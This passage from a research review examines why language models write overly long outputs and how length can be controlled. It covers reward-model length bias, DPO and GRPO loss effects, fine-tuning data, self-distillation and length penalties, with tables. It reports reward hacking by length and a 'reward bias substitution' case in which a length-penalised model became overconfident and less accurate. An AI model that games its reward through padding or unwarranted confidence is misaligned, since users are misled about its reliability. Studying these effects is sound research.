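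| Source of the preference labels | Accuracy, better answer longer | Accuracy, better answer shorter | Llama 3 8B length | Gemma 2 9B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 1,968 | 1,507 |
| GRM (2B) | 89.9% | 89.3% | 2,193 | 1,779 |
| INF (70B) | 96.7% | 95.7% | 2,201 | 1,919 |
| FsfairX (7B) | 95.1% | 77.9% | 2,368 | 1,931 |
| FsfairX with a length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 1,881 | 1,611 |

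FsfairX had by far the strongest length bias, and training on its labels produced the longest outputs. Subtracting a thousandth of a point per character from its scores shortened Llama's outputs by 21% and Gemma's by 17%. The prompts and candidate answers were the same, so the differences in length must come from the labels. This confirms, with newer models and another training method, that the reward signal affects length.

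But outputs also grew by 11% to 27% with labels from GRM and INF, which were almost equally accurate in both cases. The kind of bias this benchmark measures therefore can't explain the whole increase. The longer candidates may have been better on average, or the training method may lengthen outputs on its own.

### Undisclosed commercial training

These experiments show that, in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, preference rewards can lengthen outputs and changing the rewards can shorten them. The developers of the leading assistants don't publish their preference data, reward models or length penalties, so outside researchers can't tell how much the same mechanism explains those assistants' long answers.

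The 2026 tests make it risky to assume that a current reward model favours length. A developer whose reward model penalises verbose answers could still have a wordy assistant, for example because its fine-tuning examples were long. Another developer might have deliberately kept long answers because users preferred them in comparisons, and the two assistants would look much the same from outside.

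There is even less evidence about human references. Apart from the rough StackExchange comparison, the experiments compare a model's outputs only with those of an earlier version or another model. Comparing an assistant's samples from before and after preference training with human answers would provide the missing evidence, but only the assistant's developer can do that.

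## Experiments on fine-tuning data and training losses

Training can lengthen a model's output even without a biased reward model. The example answers used in fine-tuning may be long, the loss may treat long and short answers differently, or the model may train on its own outputs and amplify patterns already in them. Researchers have to vary either the data or the loss while keeping the other fixed to separate their effects, and few studies do this cleanly.

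### Long and short example answers

*LongWriter* (2024) directly tested the effect of example length by removing all fine-tuning examples with answers above a set length, training a model on the rest, and asking it for texts of various lengths.

| Longest example answer (words) | Longest output (words) |
|---|---|
| 500 | about 600 |
| 1,000 | about 900 |
| 2,000 | about 1,800 |

The filter also changed the number and topics of the examples, but those changes are unlikely to explain such a close match. The experiment therefore supports Quan and colleagues' view that short training examples kept 2024 models from writing much more than 2,000 words. But it only measured how much a model could write on request, so it doesn't show how much a model writes when the prompt leaves the length open.

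Short examples can shorten a model's output, whether they are used for fine-tuning or included in the prompt. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on brief answers to trivia questions cut its mean output length from 7.07 to 4.02 tokens and the standard deviation from 4.30 to 1.61. Putting a few short sample answers in the prompt instead cut the mean to 5.89 but slightly raised the standard deviation, to 4.42. Fine-tuning on examples of similar length may therefore be one reason generated lengths often vary little.

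*Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) describes an earlier and more extreme case, a 7.1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned mostly on single sentences. On a task with an average target of 1,965 characters, the model wrote so little that its BLEU score was 0. Forcing it to write at least 768 tokens raised the score to 9.05.

More recent work has fine-tuned models on long reasoning texts. The median example in *π²* (2026) had 1,480 tokens, and the models consistently wrote more after fine-tuning than before. The output lengths of one 4-billion-parameter model came to resemble those of its teacher, a larger Qwen model. For GPT-OSS-20B, the increase was largest at the low-effort setting, which is meant to keep reasoning brief.

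A model's output can get shorter as training on long examples continues. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest answers from a larger set. After the early part of training, the model's output length gradually fell while its win rate kept rising.

### Different losses on the same examples

Standard fine-tuning trains the model to predict the exact next token in the example. Other losses use a softer target. In distillation, for instance, the model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token.

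*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) compares several of these losses on the same examples. On one set of reasoning problems, standard fine-tuning produced the longest outputs and much lower accuracy than the alternatives. Since the examples were the same, the loss must have caused the difference. This doesn't prove that the standard loss makes outputs longer than the examples, since it may train the model to copy the style of long examples more closely. Testing this would require comparing each model's output lengths with those of the examples.

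Mistral's developers saw a similar difference when they trained the smallest *Ministral 3* reasoning model. Standard fine-tuning left it verbose and repetitive, and some of its outputs never ended. Distillation from a larger reasoning model reduced the verbosity. But the larger model also supplied new information, so the improvement may not come from the form of the loss alone.

Repetition could account for some of the length in other fine-tuned models too. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on reasoning texts wrote more than both their pretrained versions and models trained by reinforcement learning. One of the fine-tuned models repeated the same paragraph until it reached the length limit, without giving an answer. The fine-tuning examples presumably contained no such repetition, so errors that accumulate during generation explain the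 loop better than imitation does.

### One model through its training stages

Following one model through its training avoids the differences between developers that complicate most comparisons. Li and colleagues, whose temperature tests on competition mathematics were described earlier, did this in their self-distillation study. They fine-tuned pretrained Qwen3 models on worked reasoning, then applied GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, with rewards for correct answers. The table gives mean output length in tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

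| Model and task | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 3,000 (7%) | 14,300 (35%) | 14,200 (34%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 4,200 (30%) | 9,700 (42%) | 7,500 (38%) |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 3,400 (43%) | 6,300 (64%) | 6,200 (62%) |

All of the growth in output length came from fine-tuning, which used no reward. In mathematics, fine-tuning made outputs almost five times as long. Reinforcement learning then left the length about the same in two cases and reduced it by 23% in the third. Accuracy also rose sharply with fine-tuning, so much of the added text was probably useful.

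These figures have no human texts to compare with. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a design that could fill this gap. They cut off 3,353 human short stories at four points and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model write the rest: the pretrained model, and the same model after fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. The original endings served as references.

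The study examines variation within stories and controls for length. For stories from *The New Yorker*, topic changes from sentence to sentence were 8% less uneven in the pretrained model's output than in human writing, and 15% less uneven after fine-tuning. The same outputs could be used to calculate the ratio of model length to human length at each training stage. A change in that ratio between pretraining and fine-tuning would still be hard to interpret, because the pretrained model received only the story's opening, while the other models also received an instruction to continue it.

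### How length can enter DPO

In place of a separate reward model, direct preference optimisation (DPO) has an implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began:

implicit reward = β × Σ log (new probability of token / old probability of token)

The sum covers every token in the answer, and β sets the strength of the tie to the starting model. For a pair in which raters preferred one answer, the loss is

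loss = −log σ(reward of preferred answer − reward of rejected answer)

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose that β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01. An answer of 100 tokens then has an implicit reward of 0.1, and one of 300 tokens has 0.3. A small change per token adds up to a larger reward in a longer answer.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that this makes DPO overrate long preferred answers and underrate short ones. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead argues that DPO mainly makes the preferred answer more probable when it is the longer one, but mainly makes the rejected answer less probable when the preferred answer is shorter, which doesn't ensure that the model will write the short answer.

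A text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so DPO needs this sum to compare whole answers. Using the sum is therefore not an error in itself, but experiments are needed to determine whether it lengthens outputs in practice.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) ran the first tests in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in their conversation data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in their summarisation data. Despite these small differences, DPO produced answers about twice as long on average. Lowering β, which lets the model move further from its starting point, made them even longer.

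Park and colleagues also found that DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training pairs, but that length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained model's own outputs. They conclude that DPO, like a separate reward model, goes wrong on texts unlike its training data.

Part of that correlation would exist even if training had taught the model no preference for length. When a text comes from the trained model, the expected value of each term in the sum is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Longer outputs add up more of these terms, so they tend to have higher implicit rewards. Output length is therefore better evidence of the problem than the correlation is.

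How much a training loss lengthens outputs also depends on the model it is applied to. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) compares ways of training Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, using training answers that averaged 457 characters. On 50 test problems, the pretrained model's outputs averaged 289 characters. DPO alone raised the average to 568, and many of the outputs rambled. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples instead, outputs averaged 426 characters, and adding DPO raised that only to 446, close to the training average.

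DPO may make answers better as well as longer. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu and colleagues compared TÜLU 2 models before and after DPO and found that most of the improvement in win rate remained when the baseline answers were of similar length. DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 4.7 percentage points against the usual baseline answers and by 3.2 points against those of similar length. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 8.3 and 7.0 points.

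### Adding a length term to DPO

To counter the growth in length, Park and colleagues added a term to the difference in rewards:

reward of preferred answer − reward of rejected answer + α × (preferred length − rejected length)

The new term attributes part of the raters' choice to length, so the model learns less from a pair in which the longer answer won. If α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, the term is 0.5, which lowers the pair's weight at the start of training from 0.50 to 0.38. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

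On the conversation data, standard DPO nearly doubled output length within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate did not improve after that. With the length term, the win rate rose throughout training and ended higher, and outputs were almost half as long.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested the length term again on 30,847 judgments by 227 raters. They also tested SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* proposed this method. The table shows mean output length in tokens.

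| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| DPO with length term (α = 0.005) | 311 | 317 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 |

The length term removed 77% of the increase in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. It also overcorrected slightly, so the implicit reward favored the shorter answer on new pairs with a clear difference in length. At the published setting of 0.02, outputs dropped sharply to 138 tokens. SamPO's outputs were no shorter than standard DPO's, which is evidence against unequal token counts being the main cause on this data.

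Standard DPO's increase in output length can't be attributed to the loss alone, because the raters favoured longer answers. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, they chose it about 73% of the time. They favoured formatted answers just as strongly, yet DPO raised the share of formatted answers from the smaller model by only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. This hints that DPO is especially sensitive to length, but the two effects aren't directly comparable, because formatting is measured as a share of answers and length in tokens. A cleaner test would train on pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers are equally long.

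### Averaging the DPO reward over tokens

Some developers divide the implicit reward by the number of tokens, which changes it from a sum over tokens to an average. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses this version with a β of 5, much higher than in ordinary DPO. Each token's weight is then 5 divided by the answer's length, or 0.1 in a 50-token answer and 0.01 in a 500-token one.

*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) reports that length-normalised DPO produced shorter outputs than standard DPO when each method used its best settings. At worse settings, the difference was smaller, and length-normalised DPO produced more of the very longest outputs.

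Averaging can also make answers worse. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding it to a variant of DPO significantly lowered scores on two of the benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that the model then maximises reward per token instead of reward for the whole answer. Averaging also weakens the tie to the starting model unless developers raise β. Comparing training with and without averaging at the same β therefore changes both the averaging and the strength of the tie, and Park and colleagues found that a weaker tie lengthens outputs.

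### Length division in GRPO

GRPO draws a group of answers to each question and scores them, usually as right or wrong. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. The usual version averages each answer's loss over its tokens.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that dividing each answer's loss by its number of tokens favours long wrong answers over short wrong ones. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, its penalty per token is 0.01 when it has 100 tokens but only 0.001 when it has 1,000, so training discourages the longer answer less. Among right answers, the division favours short ones.

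The net effect on length depends on how often the model is right. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard questions increase length because most answers to them are wrong. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the bias minor in GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance in each update, and larger in GSPO, a related method.

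Liu and colleagues' corrected version of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length. In their experiments, it stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer while maintaining reasoning performance. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so comparing it with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of length division. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular PPO implementations, so the problem isn't limited to GRPO.

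Wrong answers are often longer than right ones before any such training. *R²PO* (2026) reports average answer lengths on 100 school mathematics problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Right answers stayed at 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. This increase fits Liu and colleagues' account, but it is small, and the model may have got different problems wrong after training.

Outputs can become long without this division. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained the pretrained Qwen3-4B with a loss that weights every token in a group equally. Its outputs averaged over 12,000 tokens on one set of competition problems, while the same pretrained model averaged 3,000 tokens in Li and colleagues' mathematics tests. The problems and settings differed, but the fourfold gap suggests that rewarding correct answers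 can lengthen reasoning by itself, presumably because longer attempts succeed more often.

Some of the extra reasoning did not help. When Nohara and colleagues added a length penalty, the same model reached 24.7% accuracy with about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% without the penalty. Across their experiments, however, the most common answer to a problem was right more often as outputs became longer, even where single answers became less reliable. Long reasoning may therefore be more useful to someone who samples many answers and chooses the most common one.

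Output length can also hold steady or fall during GRPO, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments when GRPO followed fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models already wrote long answers when GRPO began, so there may have been shorter successful answers for training to favour.

### Self-distillation

In on-policy self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs and a frozen copy of itself. The copy receives a worked solution to the problem, and training moves the model's next-token probabilities toward the copy's. The method uses no reward or human preference, and the copy doesn't generate answers for the model to imitate.

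Li and colleagues applied this method to models at several stages of training. The lengths in the table are mean output lengths in tokens.

| Starting model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning, mathematics | 34.7% | 2.0% | 14,300 | 32,900 |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning and GRPO, mathematics | 33.7% | 3.5% | 14,200 | 37,600 |
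| Released Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 62.3% | 57.9% | 17,800 | 19,900 |
| Released Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 58.8% | 58.6% | 7,300 | 13,400 |

In the first two cases, outputs grew by about 19,000 and 23,000 tokens while accuracy fell almost to zero. The share of outputs in the required answer format fell from 89% to 3% and from 95% to 6%. These models had largely lost the ability to finish an answer. The released Qwen3-1.7B is closer to a competent but wordy model, since its outputs nearly doubled in length with almost no change in accuracy.

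The solution given to the copy doesn't seem to explain the growth. In one test, the copy of Qwen3-1.7B received only the final answer, and the trained model's outputs still grew from 18,600 to 23,600 tokens. They grew to the same length when the copy received a deliberately wrong answer.

The copy's response style mattered more. When the researchers had models reason at length but set the copies to respond without extended reasoning, average output across three Qwen3 models fell from 18,000 to 13,300 tokens, and accuracy fell from 53.5% to 36.6%.

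Training a model on its own outputs can also make it write less without this method. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes ordinary fine-tuning on such outputs under various token budgets. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote less than one trained by a reinforcement-learning method for shortening reasoning, and the length varied less between repeated answers.

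### Reasoning length and answer length

The GRPO and self-distillation experiments mostly measured the length of reasoning, whereas people usually complain about the length of the visible answer. Poddar and colleagues found that reasoning made up most of the output of two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, even on everyday questions. A large change in total length may therefore barely change the length of the visible answer.

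*Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (2026) reports reasoning and final output lengths separately for an electronic circuit design task. Qwen3.5 9B averaged 793 words of reasoning and 141 words of final output, while Qwen3.5 27B averaged 3,369 and 186. The larger model's reasoning was 4.2 times as long, but its final output was only 1.3 times as long. Because this compares two finished models, it can't show how the final output changes when training lengthens the reasoning. The same evidence is missing for programming, where *Beyond Passing Tests* found no direct measurement of whether verbose reasoning leads to verbose code.

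Developers can also train the reasoning and the visible answer differently. In the last stage of training for the *Ministral 3* reasoning models, Mistral removed the reasoning before a reward model scored the answer. Any length bias in that reward model would have directly affected only the visible answer.

Fine-tuning data can still introduce reasoning habits into visible answers, as happened when Mistral added long reasoning texts to its chat models' examples. In one answer about number bases, a model worked through the problem, wrote "Wait, but let's check another way", and set up the same condition again. Mistral doesn't report output lengths for the different mixtures of examples, so the size of the effect on length is unknown.

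## Trials of methods for reducing excess length

Developers can shorten answers without knowing what made them long. They can ask for brevity in the prompt, stop generation earlier during decoding, or change the reward so that training no longer favours length. Most trials of these methods measure only whether the average length falls.

A remedy could also restore the human spread of lengths or improve length tracking. In the earlier worked example, the references had 40, 80, 120, 200 and 360 words, and the outputs had 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220. Suppose one remedy cuts 40 words from every output. Another gives the outputs the same five lengths as the references, but on the wrong prompts, so they have 120, 360, 80, 40 and 200 words.

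| | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 160 | 113 | – |
| Original outputs | 200 | 14 | 0.95 |
| 40 words off each output | 160 | 14 | 0.95 |
| Human lengths on the wrong prompts | 160 | 113 | −0.08 |

Both remedies bring the length ratio to exactly 1. The first leaves the outputs as bunched as before, and the second destroys the tracking.

### Asking for brevity

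Hakim tested brevity prompts on the 115 benchmark problems where small models had done better than large ones. Three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and four with 32 to 405 billion answered the problems with no length limit and then under a strict one, such as 50 words for mathematics. The limit cut the large models' median output by 60% and raised their accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%, so their lead shrank from 44.2 percentage points to 14.8.

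| Problems | No limit | Brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.1 | −7.7 |

Hakim concludes that large models' written working leads to errors. BoolQ is the exception, perhaps because its questions require combining several sentences from a passage. Prompting for only the final answer narrowed the overall gap further but lowered accuracy in both groups, so some of the working was useful.

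Hakim's choice of problems probably exaggerates the benefit. Large models had done badly on all of them, and some of those failures would have been bad luck, where a slightly different prompt would have produced the right answer. Almost any change of prompt would then have helped the large models and, by the same logic, hurt the small ones. A control prompt that changed the wording without mentioning brevity would show how much of the 26-point gain came from this effect. The two reversals also depend on only 13 problems from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU-STEM. The experiment doesn't show how brevity affects accuracy on the other 1,370 problems in the benchmark.

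### Why models miss a stated length

Models meet an upper limit far more easily than an exact target. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, gave 26 models targets of 16 to 8,192 words in English, or characters in Chinese. If d is the output's deviation from the target as a share of the target, the score for an exact target is

score = 100 × exp(5d) if the output is too short
score = 100 × exp(−2d) if it is too long

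When the instruction gives an exact length target, an output 20% too short scores 37 and one 20% too long scores 67. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had the highest average on these targets, 75.4, while 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. When the instruction gave only a maximum, 19 models scored above 90. GPT-4o, for example, scored 49.1 on exact targets and 97.0 on maximums. Meeting a maximum is weak evidence that a model can match human lengths, since a very short answer also complies. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for current ones.

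One reason models miss length targets is that they track the length of their output poorly. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three open models write 1,000 summaries of US government reports and then estimate the length of their own summaries. The errors grew with the length of the text. Llama-3.1-8B estimated word counts much more accurately than token counts, and it also met word targets better than token targets.

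Xiao and colleagues therefore gave the models an external counter. The software pauses generation at the end of each sentence, inserts a note with the length so far, and lets the model continue. The prompt explains what the note means. The table shows the average error for targets of 100 to 400 words, along with quality scores from a judge model. The quality scores are comparable only within a task.

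| Task and model | Error, prompt only | Error, with counter | Quality, prompt only | Quality, with counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 21.2 | 4.95 | 4.93 |
| Summaries, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 16.2 | 4.81 | 4.72 |
| General questions, Qwen3-8B | 46.1 | 20.9 | 8.06 | 7.50 |
| General questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.6 | 15.6 | 7.45 | 7.33 |

The counter sometimes failed. When Qwen3-8B answered general questions with token targets, its error stayed at about 60 tokens and its quality score fell from 7.83 to 6.78. Fine-tuning on answers that contained the notes largely solved this problem. With word targets, it also cut the error to 14.1 words and brought the quality score back up to 8.07.

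The counter helps a model reach a target length, but someone must choose the target. Xiao and colleagues used round targets in steps of 50, although they could have used the lengths of the expert summaries that come with the government reports. Giving the model the length of each reference would make its output lengths track the references almost perfectly, but it would also tell the model what it should have inferred from the prompt. Drawing targets at random from the human lengths would restore the human spread, but the output lengths would not track those of individual references.

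### Stopping sooner during decoding

MinimalLM, the stopping rule in *Say Less, Mean Better*, raises the stop token's score as an answer gets longer. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score. The rule changes only the stop token's score:

new score = old score + gate × uncertainty factor × 1.1 × length factor × gap

The rule raises the stop token's score by the gap between that score and the highest score, multiplied by a length factor, an uncertainty factor and a gate. The length factor rises from 0 to 1 between two positions chosen from the model's usual answer lengths. The uncertainty factor depends on the model's confidence in the next token. The gate is 1 at the end of a sentence or code block and 0 elsewhere, which prevents the rule from cutting an answer off mid-sentence. When all three multipliers reach 1, the stop token's score equals the highest score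 and the answer can end. In practice, this happens only after about 380 tokens.

MinimalLM also includes an instruction to give a complete answer within about 200 words. The developers tested the parts separately on 330 questions with Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, all with greedy decoding.

| Version | Tokens saved | Cut off mid-sentence or mid-structure | Quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
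| Unmodified models | – | 5.7% | 8.42 |
| Instruction only | 45.3% | 0.6% | 8.07 |
| Stopping rule and gate, no instruction | 19.8% | 0.3% | 8.22 |
| Stopping rule alone | 32.6% | 59.3% | 7.51 |
| Full method | 47.6% | 0.0% | 8.04 |

Most of the 47.6% saving comes from the five-sentence instruction. The stopping rule adds 2.3 percentage points on average, and more for Mistral-7B, which responded least to the instruction (17.5% with the instruction only, 23.1% with the full method). The instruction's larger effect makes sense because, under greedy decoding, changing only the stop token can remove the end of an answer but can't make the beginning more concise, whereas the instruction can make the whole answer more concise. Truncating the original answers to save as many tokens as the full method reduced quality to 6.46.

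A judge model marked requested information as missing from 22.9% of the full method's answers, compared with 12.6% for the unmodified models. Its judgments matched those of human readers poorly (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and it tended to report too many omissions. The readers found nothing missing in a sample of 24 answers.

A test with one question from each of eight subjects suggests that MinimalLM makes answer lengths more uniform. Mistral-7B's programming answer fell from 784 tokens to 300, but its mathematics answer grew from 183 to 260, presumably because the instruction mentioned 200 words. Across the eight answers, the mean fell from 529 to 332 tokens and the standard deviation from 181 to 55. Human-written texts usually vary more in length than generated ones, so a fixed word budget can bring the average closer to the human one while widening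 the difference in spread.

### Making the reward independent of length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, tried to remove length bias while training the reward model. They sort answers into bins by length and add a term to the usual preference loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × sum of differences between the bins' reward distributions

If every bin has the same distribution of rewards, an answer's length does not help predict its reward. In a test with Llama-3 8B, models trained on this reward generally had higher win rates than models trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty. A larger λ also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. Wang and colleagues present the length results only as plots, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

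They acknowledge that equal distributions are necessary for an unbiased reward, but that doesn't make them sufficient. If longer answers are better on average, as Hu and colleagues' human comparisons suggest, the added term also removes real differences in quality from the reward.

The bins also mix answers to different prompts, whereas reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues show why this matters by re-testing a correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. The correction estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts that estimate from the score. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites an average gain of 3.11 points across 33 reward models from this correction on RewardBench, a test of reward-model accuracy.

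In the re-test, five reward models each scored 64 answers per prompt. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and three reward models that had slightly favoured longer answers now favoured shorter ones. This can happen when some prompts have both long answers and high rewards, because subtracting the overall trend then penalises the longer answers to every prompt, even where longer answers had not scored higher. The method of Fein and colleagues, which finds its length direction by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt, weakened the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models.

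### Penalising length only in correct answers

For problems with checkable answers, developers can subtract a small amount from the reward for every token. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model may then learn to stop before it has solved the problem, because an early end limits its losses. A common alternative applies the penalty only to correct answers:

reward = 1 − γ × length if correct, 0 if wrong

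*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that this, too, often lowers performance. It identifies two faults: wrong answers dilute the average used to judge length, and the penalty doesn't fit the difficulty of the question. Both can arise when training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's own. Suppose correct answers have 1,000 tokens and γ is 0.0002, so each correct answer loses 0.2. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the group average falls by almost as much, and each correct answer is only 0.01 worse off. If one of 16 is correct, the average barely changes and that answer is 0.19 worse off. The penalty is therefore heaviest on hard questions, where long reasoning is most likely to be necessary.

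Nohara and colleagues tested a formula from Arora and Zanette (2025) that compares each correct answer only with other correct answers to the same prompt:

reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean length) / standard deviation)

σ is again the logistic function, and wrong answers get 0. With α at 0.5, a correct answer of average length gets 0.75, one that is a standard deviation shorter gets 0.87, and one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.63. A long correct answer still gets a higher reward than any wrong one.

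Other methods protect accuracy by adjusting the length penalty during training. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Yuan and colleagues' Short-RL penalises length only in correct answers and drops the penalty if accuracy in a training batch falls. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the penalty's strength as accuracy changes. On mathematics benchmarks, it cut output length by more than half at comparable accuracy and avoided the training collapse that a fixed penalty can cause.

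These penalties are meant to lower the average length. Two other rewards come closer to fitting length to the prompt. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares a model's accuracy with short and long reasoning on each question. The reward then favours shorter or longer outputs, depending on which kind of reasoning was more accurate. This fits length to what makes the model more accurate, which may differ from the length people write.

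*Read Before You Use* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses the length of the dataset's own answer. If G is that length and L the length of the model's answer, both in words, then

penalty = ½ × min(1, max(0, L − 2G) / 2G)

The model can write up to twice as many words as the dataset's answer without a penalty. If that answer has 50 words, the model loses 0.25 points at 150 words and 0.5 points at 200 or more. There is no penalty for answers that are too short. Comparing the correlation between the two lengths before and after training would show whether the model had learned to adjust its length to that of the expected answer.

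### Length control for open-ended requests

Length penalties that apply only to correct answers can't be used for open-ended requests, which have no correct answer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proposes GR³, which multiplies each answer's reward by a factor based on its length relative to the other answers in its group. The paper reports that this reduced length by over 40% on reasoning tasks with no loss of performance.

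Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found that GR³ did worse on open-ended requests. The problem is that graded rewards often differ only slightly within a group, so a length adjustment can reverse their order relative to the average. Suppose the group's average reward is 0.50 and a long answer scores 0.52. If bonuses for shorter answers raise the average by 0.05, the long answer is now 0.03 below it. Training then makes that answer less likely, even though its original score was above average. In stored groups of answers, GR³ caused such reversals for 11.73% of answers with graded rewards, but for only 0.30% when Weng and colleagues turned the same rewards into yes-or-no scores.

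The paper's own method, QGLAS, first calculates each answer's advantage from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to answers of above-average quality that are shorter than the other above-average answers. The bonus is smaller when the above-average answers clearly differ in quality, and it can't change an advantage's sign. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks and mean output length in tokens, including reasoning. GRLC is another method that adjusts the reward for length.

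| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Qwen3-4B length | GLM-4.7-Flash score | GLM-4.7-Flash length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

QGLAS cut length by about 32% relative to training on quality alone and kept practically all of the gain in average score. However, on IFBench, a test of following instructions, GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 53.0 to 40.1 after training on quality alone and to 39.0 with QGLAS. The lengths include reasoning, so it is unclear how much shorter the visible answers became.

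### How correcting one bias can shift another

A reward that no longer favours length may instead favour another feature that varies with length, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a recent open reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times. Besides length, they measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia questions in its own words and states its confidence. Calibration error is the typical gap between that confidence and the model's accuracy.

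| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The stronger penalty shortened answers by 17%. It also made the model slightly more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, while multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Training without a penalty had none of these side effects, so the penalty must have caused them. The model's stated confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were correct.

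Lamparth and colleagues propose that reward models score confident answers higher and that hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages hedging and the model can earn more reward by sounding sure. They didn't test this mechanism directly. Accuracy fell by 0.15 while confidence rose by only 0.04, so lower accuracy accounts for most of the increase in calibration error. The result is clearer evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage than that it shifts optimization pressure from length to confidence. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the stronger penalty is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52.

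The theory shows when to expect side effects. In a simple case, where the reward is a weighted sum of normally distributed features, removing a reward of w per token changes the average of another feature by

change = −w × covariance of length and that feature / β

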